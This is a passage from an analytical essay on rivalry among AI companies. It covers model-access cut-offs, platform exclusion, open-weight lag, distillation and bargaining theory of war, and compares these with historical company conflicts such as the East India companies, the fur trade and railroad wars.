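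Cursor still had models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX itself. Its users could also keep using OpenAI's models by connecting directly to OpenAI with their own access keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The law offered less help, because European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who want to leave a supplier but do not protect them when the supplier withdraws, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

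The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now renamed Grok Build, and adds its newest ones. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI did not explain its reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect the value of what it had just bought. If those guesses are right, financial interest led two companies whose leaders detest each other to settle within about three months.

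In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the system businesses use to send messages on WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, other companies could no longer use it to offer general-purpose chatbots, which left Meta's own assistant without competitors inside the app. Meta said it had built the system for businesses serving their customers and that chatbots put too much strain on it.

OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and told them to move to its own app or website. Microsoft also withdrew its Copilot chatbot from WhatsApp. Both companies had other ways to reach users, but smaller companies that had built their assistants around WhatsApp did not, and some complained to competition authorities.

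Those authorities acted unusually quickly. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. Brazil's authority issued an order in January, which Meta contested. In February the Commission told Meta it intended to impose temporary measures. Meta exempted Italian and Brazilian phone numbers from the terms, and in March it offered to let rival chatbots back in across Europe for a year if they paid a fee for each message. This offer did not necessarily end the problem, because a high enough fee can exclude a small company as effectively as a ban.

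Platform owners can hurt a rival more by blocking its access to customers than by denying it a model, because models have proved easier to replace than users. A coding tool can switch models almost at once, and many of its customers want a choice of models anyway. Someone who builds a chatbot for WhatsApp cannot persuade two billion people to install a different messaging app. Developers depend on Apple and Google in the same way, because the two companies' app stores and phone operating systems determine which software most people can easily install. Blocking access works best against newcomers who are not yet well known.

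### How models leak to rivals

A company that loses access to every closed model can still use an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough compute can run it, and the developer cannot easily withdraw it. How much this helps the company depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In November 2024 it estimated that the best ones were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. It has also estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates cover different groups of models and do not show a steady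 trend. They also exclude unreleased models. Still, a customer who is refused access can probably use an open-weight model about as good as the frontier was three months to a year earlier.

Open-weight models would have been enough to keep Windsurf or Cursor in business, but they would not be enough if a lead of a few months became decisive. They also exist only because some companies choose to give them away, and those companies could stop.

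Rivals can also copy closed models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model thousands of questions, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University did this with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600 and got a small model that seemed to follow instructions about as well as the original.

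Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that such copies picked up the original's style but little of its knowledge. People who compared the answers were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed hardly any improvement on tasks that the copied examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that building a better underlying model would help more. Their copies were small, however, and a developer with a strong model of its own and millions of well-chosen examples may gain much more.

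Some developers appear to have tried to copy a rival's model from its outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so by its account refusing to sell there had not kept the companies out. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped. OpenAI also seems to take the risk seriously, since it insists on controlling how SpaceX uses the outputs of OpenAI's models.

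Owners can make their models harder to copy by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the steps a model takes to reach an answer, but they cannot hide the answers and still have a product to sell. Copying does not get around a shortage of chips, however, because the copier still needs compute to train its own model and run it for customers. Compute therefore comes closest to a chokepoint among the things an owner could withhold from a frontier developer.

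### What would show that a chokepoint was decisive

The companies that owners have refused so far either had good alternatives or were too small to affect the ranking of the leading developers. Much stronger evidence that a refusal can set a rival back would be a well-funded frontier developer that was refused an input by a rival, dropped out of the leading group, and was still behind 18 months later, when replacement capacity should have arrived. Its decline would have to begin with the refusal, since developers also fall behind through their own mistakes.

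The SpaceX contracts could provide such a case in 2027. If SpaceX takes back its chips and Anthropic releases its next model a few months late, the refusal will have harmed Anthropic, but not decisively. If Anthropic's customers leave and it cannot catch up even after buying new capacity, other developers will have good reason to fear the companies they rent compute from.

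## Why rivals might fight when a settlement would cost less

OpenAI and SpaceX took about three months to settle their dispute over the coding tool Cursor. Economists would expect a settlement, because a fight takes money and time, drives away customers, and leaves the two sides with less to share. If both can foresee roughly how the fight would end, they can agree on that outcome at the start and avoid those losses.

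Yet people do fight, and political scientists who study war have thought hardest about why. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that an explanation of a war must show what kept the two sides from finding a deal both would have preferred, as well as why war looked attractive to a leader. The argument that owners will struggle for power does not meet this requirement as it stands, because it explains why each owner badly wants to win but not why they cannot settle.

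### What a contest wastes

Economists often study the cost of fighting with a contest model that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. Rivals spend money to win a prize, and in the simplest version each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A company that spends $30 million against a rival's $10 million has a 75% chance of winning. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* classes military combat, election campaigns, industrial disputes and lawsuits as contests of this kind.

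Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each will spend 25. At that level, one more unit of spending raises a rival's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth one unit, so neither gains by spending more or less. Together they spend half the value of the prize. With five equal rivals, each spends 16, for a total of 80.

In a more decisive contest, a small advantage in spending gives a large advantage in the odds. If each company's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its spending, a company that outspends its rival two to one wins four times in five instead of two times in three. Two rivals would then spend 50 each, which together equals the full value of the prize.

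In general, each of *n* equal rivals spends *m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², where *V* is the value of the prize and *m* is the exponent on spending, which is 1 in the simple version and 2 in the squared one. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives this formula for exponents up to 1. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a more general result, in which two rivals follow the formula up to an exponent of 2. At exponents of 2 or more, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average, however many rivals there are.

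In the simple version, two rivals together waste less than five, so having only a few large companies does not by itself make a rivalry more wasteful. A larger prize or a more decisive contest does. Two owners like the one who valued victory at $35 billion, once he had counted his wish for power and his fear of a rival, would spend $8.75 billion each. If they cared only about the $10 billion in profit, they would spend $2.5 billion each.

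Nobody seems to know how decisive the contest over AI is, meaning how much outspending a rival improves a company's chance of winning. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) knew of no empirical estimates of decisiveness for any kind of conflict. Outspending a rival achieves little if leads stay short, but if leads compound, the contest could be decisive enough for the companies to spend most of the value of what they are competing for.

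The odds of winning may also depend on the difference in spending rather than the ratio, as Hirshleifer suggested. If they depend on the ratio, a company that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends a dollar, so somebody always spends. If they depend on the difference, it keeps some chance of winning, and neither of two equal rivals competing for a prize worth 100 units will start spending if the first unit would raise its chance by less than one percentage point. A company whose customers rarely leave may be in this position and able to ignore some attacks.

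In the experiments that *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews, people often spend more than the model predicts. Overconfidence may be one reason, but its effect depends on the number of rivals. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) finds that it makes two rivals spend less but can make many rivals spend more, as long as each still expects to lose and tries to catch up. Five frontier developers run by very confident people are probably closer to the case with many rivals.

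Developers also compete through a series of models rather than in a single battle. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals in a series of battles spend less than the whole prize on average if a limited number of victories can end the series. The upper limit on their spending approaches the whole prize as that number grows. The proof does not apply to battles as decisive as those in the squared example, where spending on a single battle already equals the whole prize.

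The model exaggerates the waste because it treats all spending as lost. A developer that falls behind can still use or sell its computing capacity, and its customers have had good AI models in the meantime. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight for a monopoly, from contests such as research races, which a government might want to subsidise. Spending on lobbying and sabotage is of the first kind, while spending on better AI models is mostly of the second.

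Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that the less productive side can have more reason to fight. In one of their models, two sides divide their resources between making goods and fighting over everything that both have made, with no court to protect either. If they start with equal resources but one is four times as productive, the less productive side puts twice as much into fighting and wins two times in three, because it gives up less output for each dollar it moves from work to fighting. A developer whose models few people want would have the same reason to turn to lawsuits or sabotage, but courts that protect property remove much of that incentive.

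### The deal both sides should prefer

In the simple contest between two equal rivals, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning a prize of 100, so each expects a net gain of 25. If they split the prize equally and spent nothing, each would gain 50.

Fearon makes the same point about a fight with a fixed cost. If two sides have even odds of winning 100 and the fight costs each side 10, each expects 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

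Hatred between the owners narrows the range of splits that both would accept, but it does not necessarily close it. Suppose each owner fears his rival getting the prize as much as he wants it himself, so that the difference between winning and losing is worth 200 to him. A fight still costs each of them 10, and both would still prefer an agreed split that reflects the odds. But the range shrinks to between 45% and 55% of the prize, which leaves less room for error. Fear makes a settlement harder still if an owner cannot bear his rival having any share.

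The costs of a fight also discourage only the people who bear them. Fearon deliberately left out cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thought such cases very important in practice. Companies have a milder form of this problem. An owner with most of the votes but 40% of the stock bears only 40% of what a fight costs his company, but keeps all of any power he wins. Neither side has to consider the harm to others, such as a hospital that loses its cloud service because of the fight.

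### When one side is about to grow stronger

Suppose that A and B compete for a prize worth 10 now and 100 later. A fight now would give the winner both and cost each side 10, and A would win half of the time. A therefore expects 0.5 × 110 − 10 = 45. If they wait, B will grow stronger. The result depends on how much stronger:

| | B would win 90% of later fights | B would win 60% of later fights |
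|---|---|---|
| A expects from fighting now | 45 | 45 |
| B can expect from fighting later | 80 | 50 |
| Most that B will concede later | 20 | 50 |
| Most that A can get by waiting, including the 10 now | 30 | 60 |
| Result | A fights now | Peace is possible |

At 90%, A's decision to fight now leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. B expects only 45 from a fight now, so it would be willing to promise A 35 or slightly more later. A would then do as well as by fighting, and B would keep about 65. But once B is stronger, it can expect 80 if it breaks the promise and fights. The commitment problem is that A can foresee this and so has no reason to rely on B's promise.

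*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by keeping the peace. In the example, peace saves 20, the combined cost of fighting. If B's chance of winning rises to 90%, what it can get by fighting rises by 35, from 45 to 80, and peace breaks down. If its chance rises only to 60%, the increase is 5 and peace can hold. At 75%, the increase equals the 20 saved by peace.

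Two rivals can fight even when they understand each other perfectly and the declining one has no reason to fear an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. An AI company could likewise expect its rival to stay entirely within the law and still fear the terms that rival would offer for chips, customers or access once it was far ahead.

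The quarrel at OpenAI in 2017 fits this pattern well. Musk promised that if he got control he would soon give it up, but by then the other founders would have had little power to make him do so. A promise they could enforce might have kept him at OpenAI.

How much the future is worth matters as well as how far power shifts. If B's chance rises to 90% but the later prize is worth less than 62.5, A does better to wait. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain why a long future can make rivals more likely to fight, although many people assume it makes them cooperate. A fight may change the balance for years, so a side that cares more about those years has more reason to accept the losses from fighting. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this in a laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future grew more important. Owners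 who believe that the first company to build AGI will dominate for decades are therefore especially likely to see a reason to fight, whether or not the belief is true.

Sometimes a settlement would shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An AI company could refuse to license a crucial training method to a rival for the same reason. Fearon notes, however, that this causes war only if even the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the odds of winning. Chips are easy to hand over in small lots, so a dispute over compute should be easier to settle than one over a secret that gives a rival its full advantage at once.

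The cost of endless racing can also give rivals a reason to fight, even if neither is growing stronger. Powell observes that a state may attack because continuing to deter its enemy would cost more than it expects to lose by removing the threat. Suppose two equal companies compete for a prize of 100 every year for five years. In the simple contest, each expects to net 25 a year, or 125 in all. If a single fight at the start cost each of them 100 and gave the winner the whole 500, each would expect to net 150. Sharing the market peacefully would give each of them 250, but they would have to trust each other to stop racing.

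### First strikes, bluffs and prizes that cannot be shared

An advantage in attacking first can also prevent a settlement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Suppose a fight over 100 costs each side 10 and whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each side expects 60 from attacking first, and no split of 100 can give both 60. If the attacker won only 55% of the time, each would need just 45 to stay peaceful.

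A secret attack on a rival's models or data centres might give the attacker a first-strike advantage. But a company that survives the attack can retaliate, sue or go to the authorities. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, even in 1914. He thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Rivals can also disagree about who would win. If a fight over 100 costs each side 10 and both think they have a 70% chance, each wants at least 60 to settle, so no deal is possible. In principle, they could compare their evidence and correct the mistake. Fearon argues that they don't because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and gains by exaggerating or hiding that strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even.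 If Japan had announced how good its army was, Russia would not have believed it, and explaining Japan's plans would have spoiled them.

AI developers have similar secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about states racing to build superintelligence, points out that satellites can help outsiders estimate the size of a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and people. He expects bargaining to be difficult partly because AI abilities are hard to measure and can improve suddenly. Both problems would affect bargaining between companies that own such systems.

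However, companies reveal more than armies do. Rivals learned from Anthropic's prospectus how much the company spends on compute and how heavily it depends on its suppliers. They would learn still more if leading developers examined one another's models before release, as Musk has proposed.

More information does not always prevent a fight. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. Britain went to war after it became more certain that it could not satisfy him. Similarly, a developer that inspected a rival's unreleased model might discover that it had only months left to act.

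Some prizes seem impossible to divide. OpenAI could have only one chief executive, and perhaps only one company can be first to build AGI. Fearon thought that side payments usually get around this problem. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two sides with even odds of winning a fight could toss a coin for an indivisible prize worth 100. Each would expect 50 from the toss, but only 40 from a fight that costs each side 10. They fight if the loser of the toss cannot be trusted to accept the result.

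### What companies can do that states cannot

Fearon and Powell write about states, which have no court above them to enforce a deal, while companies usually have one. Powell compares a peaceful settlement between states to two companies choosing binding arbitration because a lawsuit would cost more. Arbitration works only if the loser cannot refuse to comply.

A court doesn't have to be perfect to solve the problem. In the first example, B gains 15 by breaking its promise, since it can expect 80 instead of 65. If a court would make it pay the promised 35 as damages, B will keep its promise as long as its chance of losing in court is above about 43%. The court has to be more reliable when more is at stake. If the later prize were worth 1,000 and the costs stayed the same, B would have to promise A 485, and it would keep that promise only if its chance of losing in court were above about 77%.

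Owners already use contracts in this way. OpenAI did not trust Musk's businesses, but it settled the dispute over Cursor with a contract that gives OpenAI's models stronger protection. It also committed some of its later revenue to Microsoft, a competitor, in their revised agreement. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google bind the parties much less, because either side can leave at short notice once the fixed periods end.

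B could give A 35% of its stock now instead of promising A 35 out of 100 later. A would then gain from B's success and have less reason to attack, and B could not take the stock back. States have occasionally done something similar. Fearon mentions that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. Google and Amazon bought into Anthropic to make money, but their stakes may also somewhat reduce their reasons to attack it.

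A merger is the most complete settlement, because the two companies no longer have separate profits to fight over. In the example, A and B are worth 110 together and each expects 45 from a fight, so both gain from a merger that gives A between about 41% and 59% of the combined company. Private rivals have ended very costly conflicts this way. If one owner sells their stake and leaves, the merger doesn't require lasting trust between the owners.

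Companies therefore have several ways to avoid the bargaining failures that can lead states to war. Even when none of these works, a fight is not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares predicting a particular war to predicting a coin toss.

### When contracts and shares would fail

A contract is little use if nobody can tell that a company has broken it. A court can check whether SpaceX delivered 110,000 chips, but it would be much harder to check whether a developer had secretly trained a more powerful model than agreed, or copied a rival's outputs to do it.

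Courts can also be too slow. Musk's suit against OpenAI took nearly two years to reach a verdict, longer than most leads in frontier AI have lasted. The prospect of damages can still deter a company that expects to be around to pay them, but a late award does not restore the victim's position. An American developer and a Chinese one may also struggle to find a court that both would obey.

Competition law, which protects the public from cartels, may also forbid a settlement that would end a dangerous rivalry. If two leading developers agreed to divide the market or stop racing, they could be breaking the law, and a court would not enforce the agreement if it found that they were. Authorities could also block a merger on competition grounds, with good reason, since the merged company might become the single winner that many people fear even more than rivalry.

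Settlements based on shares or mergers work best for owners who want money. Non-voting stock does not reassure an owner who fears what his rival will do with power. A merger raises the question of who will be in charge. Musk and OpenAI's other founders had already fallen out over control of the company when he proposed merging it into Tesla.

All of these tools work only if the winner still obeys the courts. The essay on competition between states argues that a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence could ignore its earlier treaties because nobody could punish it. A company could ignore its contracts in the same way only if it became stronger than its own government, or if that government stopped enforcing them. Rivals that expected either outcome would have reason to act beforehand, while a court could still help them or an attack could still succeed.

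The contracts companies sign are some evidence of what they expect. Amazon has accepted Anthropic's promise to keep buying Amazon's cloud services until 2036. Amazon would have little reason to rely on that promise if it expected Anthropic to be too powerful by then for courts to enforce the contract. Anthropic's signature is weaker evidence, because a company that expected to become that powerful would lose nothing by signing.

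## When powerful private rivals used force, and when they settled

Anthropic's promise to keep buying from Amazon until 2036 has some value because a court will probably still exist to enforce it. Many powerful companies of the past had no such court, or one that was months away by sea. Some killed their rivals' employees, others merged or divided the market, and a few did all of these in turn.

The table compares eight rivalries. The first five are known for violence or large-scale bribery. The last three ended in a bargain, and the table includes them because a list of only famous fights would make private rivalry look more dangerous than it is.

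| Rivals | What they contested | Where their force came from | The state's hold | Deaths and losses | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and English East India companies, 1618–1623 | Cloves, nutmeg and pepper | Their own ships, forts and soldiers | Almost none | 21 executed at Ambon, others killed in earlier fighting | The English company left the Spice Islands |
| Hudson's Bay and North West companies, 1812–1821 | Furs, and food for the canoe crews | Employees, Métis allies, discharged soldiers | Weak | 22 killed at Seven Oaks, 18 starved on the Peace River | Merger under government pressure |
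| Cornelius Vanderbilt and the Erie Railway's directors, 1868 | Control of the railway | Friendly judges, bribed legislators, hired guards | Firm, but officials were for sale | No deaths, millions of dollars of shareholders' money | The railway bought Vanderbilt out |
| Santa Fe and Rio Grande railroads, 1878–1880 | A canyon on the way to silver mines | Gunmen, railway workers, sheriffs | Thin policing, but a working supreme court | A few deaths at most | A court ruling, then a division of territory |
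| Owners of Russian aluminium smelters, 1990s | Newly privatised smelters | Gangs, security firms, friendly officials | Weak | Dozens of killings by most accounts | Mergers from 2000 |
| Old and new English East India companies, 1698–1709 | The monopoly of English trade with Asia | Votes in Parliament, Mughal officials in India | Firm in England | No battles, but the cost of two rival organisations | Merger |
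| New York Central and Pennsylvania railroads, 1885 | Rail traffic | None | Firm | Money spent on duplicate lines | An exchange arranged by a banker |
| United Fruit and Cuyamel Fruit, to 1929 | Banana land on a disputed border | The governments on either side of the border | Weak locally, firm in the United States | A border crisis in 1928 | United Fruit bought Cuyamel |

### Companies that could tax and make war

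A company-state was a business with some of the powers of a government. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) explains that a monarch or legislature gave a group of merchants a charter, with a monopoly on certain trade in one part of the world. The charter also let them found colonies, try criminals, mint coins, collect taxes, and make war and peace with non-European rulers. Investors owned the company and expected a profit. Governments handed over these powers because they had too little money and too few ships to rule across an ocean themselves, and a monopoly was the cheapest way to persuade merchants to take the risk.

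The historian Philip Stern made the term well known with *The Company-State* (2011), a study of the English East India Company. Stern argues that the company governed from the start, whereas older accounts had it trading fairly peacefully for 150 years and then becoming a ruler almost by accident after its victory at Plassey in 1757. The company's officials in Madras decided who could carry an umbrella, according to a review by Peers (2012), and by the late 1680s the company was at war with both Siam and the ruler of Bengal. Swati Srivastava, in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), quotes the directors writing in 1689 that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

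A charter did not make a company strong, though. Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books, objects that many company-states were small and short-lived. The Royal African Company lost six of every ten men within a year of sending them out, and in 1727 the kingdom of Dahomey easily drove it from its fort at Whydah.

People who compare AI companies with the East India Company often mention the size of its army. Mukunda's essay in The Star puts it at "some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own", all sworn to the company, but gives no date. The number is close to the army's peak in the early nineteenth century, but the comparison with Britain's army fits a smaller, earlier figure. Dalrymple (2019), in *The Anarchy*, gives about 200,000 men in 1803 and calls that twice the size of the British army. Colley gives a quarter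 of a million by 1815, when Britain's own army was about as large after two decades of war with France. Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* (1995) lists 216,175 Indian soldiers and 29,065 Europeans in 1822, about 245,000 in total, and just over 250,000 men in 1828. The Europeans probably include regiments of the king's army serving in India, which were not sworn to the company.

This army is also weak evidence of how companies treat each other. Before 1750 the English company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers in India. It built the large army later, to fight Indian states and the French. According to a review of *Outsourcing Empire* in the history journal Connections, the French East India company, owned and directed by the French state, was the first to raise armies and take territory, and the English company followed even where this was unprofitable. The cost made the English company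 dependent on money from Parliament, which then demanded a say in its conduct.

### Ambon, 1623

In the early seventeenth century, nearly all the world's cloves came from Ambon and a few nearby islands, and nearly all its nutmeg from the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. Whoever held a handful of harbours could control the world's supply of both spices, and the Dutch company wanted all of it. By the end of 1621 it had conquered Banda and killed, enslaved or driven out about 14,000 of perhaps 15,000 inhabitants.

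The Dutch and English companies had also fought each other. In the winter of 1618 an English fleet joined a local ruler in attacking the Dutch post at Jayakarta, now Jakarta. The two governments were on good terms in Europe and imposed a settlement. A treaty of 1619 entitled the English company to a third of the Spice Islands trade and required it to pay a third of the garrisons' cost.

The companies' men had to carry out this bargain on islands where nobody could enforce it. In February 1623 the Dutch on Ambon arrested one of their own Japanese soldiers, who had been asking about their fort's defences. Under torture, he described an English plot to seize it. The English had fewer than twenty men on the island and hardly any weapons. The Dutch tortured them too, partly by what is now called waterboarding, and then executed ten of them along with eleven other men, most of them Japanese. Historians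 still disagree about whether there was a plot. The treaty gave the English a right to be there, although Colley describes them as having "dared to trespass".

The news took more than a year to reach London. The English company had already been planning to close its posts on the island because it could not afford its share of the garrisons, and it soon gave up the Spice Islands almost entirely. In 1654, after England and the Netherlands had fought a war, the Dutch company agreed to pay £85,000 to the English company and £3,615 to the heirs of the men executed 31 years earlier. The Dutch kept their hold on the clove trade.

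Both companies could have made money under the treaty, but it failed because of a commitment problem. The stronger company gained by breaking it, and the governments that had signed it were too far away to object in time. Colley quotes a Dutch official in the East who wrote that his directors at home could decide what they liked, but "we do things here as we best understand and decide them".

### The fur trade, 1812–1821

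The Hudson's Bay Company had held a royal charter over a vast part of what is now Canada since 1670. People died in its fur-trade rivalry with the North West Company, a partnership based in Montreal.

The North West Company's canoe crews travelled thousands of kilometres each summer and had no time to hunt, so they lived on pemmican, dried buffalo meat pounded together with fat. Much of it came from the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent who lived around the Red River, near present-day Winnipeg. In 1811 the Hudson's Bay Company granted 300,000 square kilometres of this region to Lord Selkirk, one of its largest shareholders, who wanted land for poor Scottish settlers. In January 1814 Selkirk's governor, Miles Macdonell, banned the export of pemmican. He said the settlers needed the food, but the ban also closed what this report calls a chokepoint, because it threatened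 to stop the North West Company's canoes.

The North West Company's first countermeasures were fairly mild. One of its partners, who was also a magistrate, issued a warrant for Macdonell's arrest. The company offered the settlers free passage to eastern Canada, and in 1815 most of them accepted. That winter the company was much more brutal on the Peace River, far to the north-west. William MacKintosh, one of its traders, refused to share food with a starving party from the Hudson's Bay Company and persuaded local hunters to refuse as well. Fifteen men, a clerk, a woman and a child died. The North West Company made MacKintosh a partner in 1816.

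On 19 June of that year, about 60 men, most of them Métis, were taking pemmican past the settlement under the command of Cuthbert Grant. Macdonell's successor, Robert Semple, confronted them at Seven Oaks with about two dozen men. In the fight that followed, Grant's men killed Semple and 20 others and lost one of their own. A government commissioner later concluded that Semple's side had almost certainly fired first. Many of the Métis were defending their own right to sell food and were not simply the North West Company's soldiers.

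Selkirk was already on his way west with about 90 discharged soldiers, whom he had hired with a promise of land. He too had become a magistrate. In August he used his authority and the soldiers to seize Fort William, his rival's inland headquarters on Lake Superior, and arrest the partners he found there.

The two sides spent the next few years prosecuting each other in Canadian courts, with few convictions. Lack of money did more to end the conflict. By 1820 neither company could easily afford to continue, and 18 of the North West Company's partners in the field had sent two colleagues to London to find out what terms the Hudson's Bay Company would offer. Selkirk died that April. The British government pressed for a merger, and in 1821 the companies combined under the Hudson's Bay name. The senior traders of both companies, who had recently been arresting each other, now shared 40% of the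 profits and so had a reason to cooperate.

This peace hurt Indigenous trappers, because in most places they now had only one company to sell to. The refusal of food on the Peace River had killed nearly as many people as the battle. On the scale of conflict, that refusal would count as exclusion, three steps below armed force.

### Fights under a working government

In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt, who controlled the New York Central railroad, tried to buy a majority of the competing Erie Railway. Three of Erie's directors, Daniel Drew, Jay Gould and James Fisk, kept printing new shares and selling them to him. Vanderbilt found a judge who ordered them to stop, and they found other judges who ordered the opposite. When Vanderbilt's judge moved to arrest the directors, they took several million dollars in cash across the river to New Jersey and shut themselves in a hotel with hired guards and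 a few small cannon. Gould then went to the state capital, Albany, with a large sum of money, and the legislature made the new shares legal. Vanderbilt, who had been paying legislators too, settled, and Erie bought back many of his shares at the expense of its remaining shareholders.

Nobody died in 1868, and the cannon was never fired. But in 1869 Gould and Fisk tried to take over a smaller line in the same state, the Albany & Susquehanna. Both sides again obtained contradictory court orders, but this time each also held one end of the railway and sent a train full of men to take the rest. The trains met head-on near a tunnel, several hundred men fought with clubs and some guns, and the governor sent in the militia. The law and two of the main participants were the same as in 1868. The obvious difference is that a crowd could physically occupy the railway, but not the shares fought over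 the year before.

Two railroads fought over the Royal Gorge in Colorado. This canyon on the Arkansas River led toward Leadville, where a silver rush had begun, and some stretches had room for only one track. In April 1878 crews of the Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe got there a few hours before those of the Denver & Rio Grande. The Rio Grande's men built stone forts above the route, and the Santa Fe later hired gunmen from Kansas to guard its stations. In April 1879 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Rio Grande had the prior right to the canyon. Fighting over the lines continued that June, when the Rio Grande's men seized stations with the help of sheriffs and a state judge's order. There were few casualties, though accounts of them differ.

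The Supreme Court's ruling determined which company had the stronger bargaining position, though it didn't stop the trouble at once. The companies settled early in 1880, after Gould had bought into the Rio Grande and threatened the Santa Fe with competing lines. The Rio Grande paid $1.8 million for the track the Santa Fe had built, and each company agreed to stay out of the other's territory.

Russia's aluminium wars were far deadlier. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Siberian smelter could make metal with very cheap electricity and sell it abroad for dollars. Legal ownership offered limited protection. In 1994 the managers of the Krasnoyarsk smelter deleted a foreign trading group, Trans-World, from the list of shareholders, wiping out its stake of about a fifth. Over the decade, gunmen killed managers, traders and bankers connected with the industry. By most accounts dozens of people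 died, but no reliable count exists, and courts never established who ordered most of the killings.

Russia had plenty of police and soldiers at the time, but many were badly paid, and some worked for one side or another. In 2000 the groups around Roman Abramovich and Oleg Deripaska combined most of the large smelters into one company, Rusal. The killing died down as ownership became concentrated, but the Russian state was also recovering in those years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

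### Rivals who made a bargain

The English East India Company treated rivals at home differently from how it treated the Dutch company. For decades it had used the courts against English merchants who ignored its monopoly. Srivastava recounts that in 1682 it sued one of them, Thomas Sandys, had the Admiralty stop his ship on the Thames, and later won the case. The company also paid for political support. According to Dalrymple, in 1693 it was spending £1,200 a year on members of Parliament and ministers, and an inquiry sent its governor to prison.

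The English East India Company's opponents grew in number, and in 1698 they got an Act of Parliament that created a second company. The old company bought £315,000 of the new one's stock. The two competed for votes in London and for goods in India, where the new company's representative persuaded Mughal officials to lock up the old company's chief. Paying for two sets of ships and offices ruined the profits of both. They agreed to merge in 1702 and completed the merger in 1709, after a government minister had settled the remaining terms.

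This merger came some 80 years after Ambon, and the English company was far weaker than its Dutch rival in 1623, so the presence of a government is not the only difference between the two cases. Still, the old and new English companies both owed their existence to Parliament, and neither could expect to defeat the other by executing its staff.

In 1885 the Pennsylvania Railroad was suspected of backing the West Shore line, which ran parallel to the New York Central along the Hudson. William Vanderbilt of the New York Central was helping to finance the South Pennsylvania, which was being built parallel to the Pennsylvania's main line. The new competition drove down fares and share prices. In July the banker J. P. Morgan, who had sold New York Central shares to British investors, took executives of both railroads out on his yacht and kept them there until they agreed that the New York Central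 would lease the West Shore and the Pennsylvania would take over the South Pennsylvania.

A Pennsylvania court blocked the second part of the exchange because the state's constitution forbade railroads to buy parallel lines. The ruling made little difference to the peace because Vanderbilt had stopped building, and the South Pennsylvania's half-dug tunnels stood empty for half a century. A settlement between companies can hold even if a court will not enforce part of it, as long as neither side wants to start spending again. It can also hurt customers, who in this case lost the prospect of a second railroad.

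In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, the owner of Cuyamel Fruit, paid for an expedition that overthrew the government of Honduras, which was about to give American bankers control of its customs and end his tax privileges. In the 1920s his company and the much larger United Fruit wanted the same banana land along the border between Honduras and Guatemala. Honduras backed Cuyamel's claims and Guatemala backed United Fruit's, and in 1928 the two countries came close to war. The next year United Fruit bought Cuyamel for 300,000 of its own shares, worth about $31.5 million. Zemurray, now United Fruit's largest shareholder, retired. An international tribunal drew the border in 1933.

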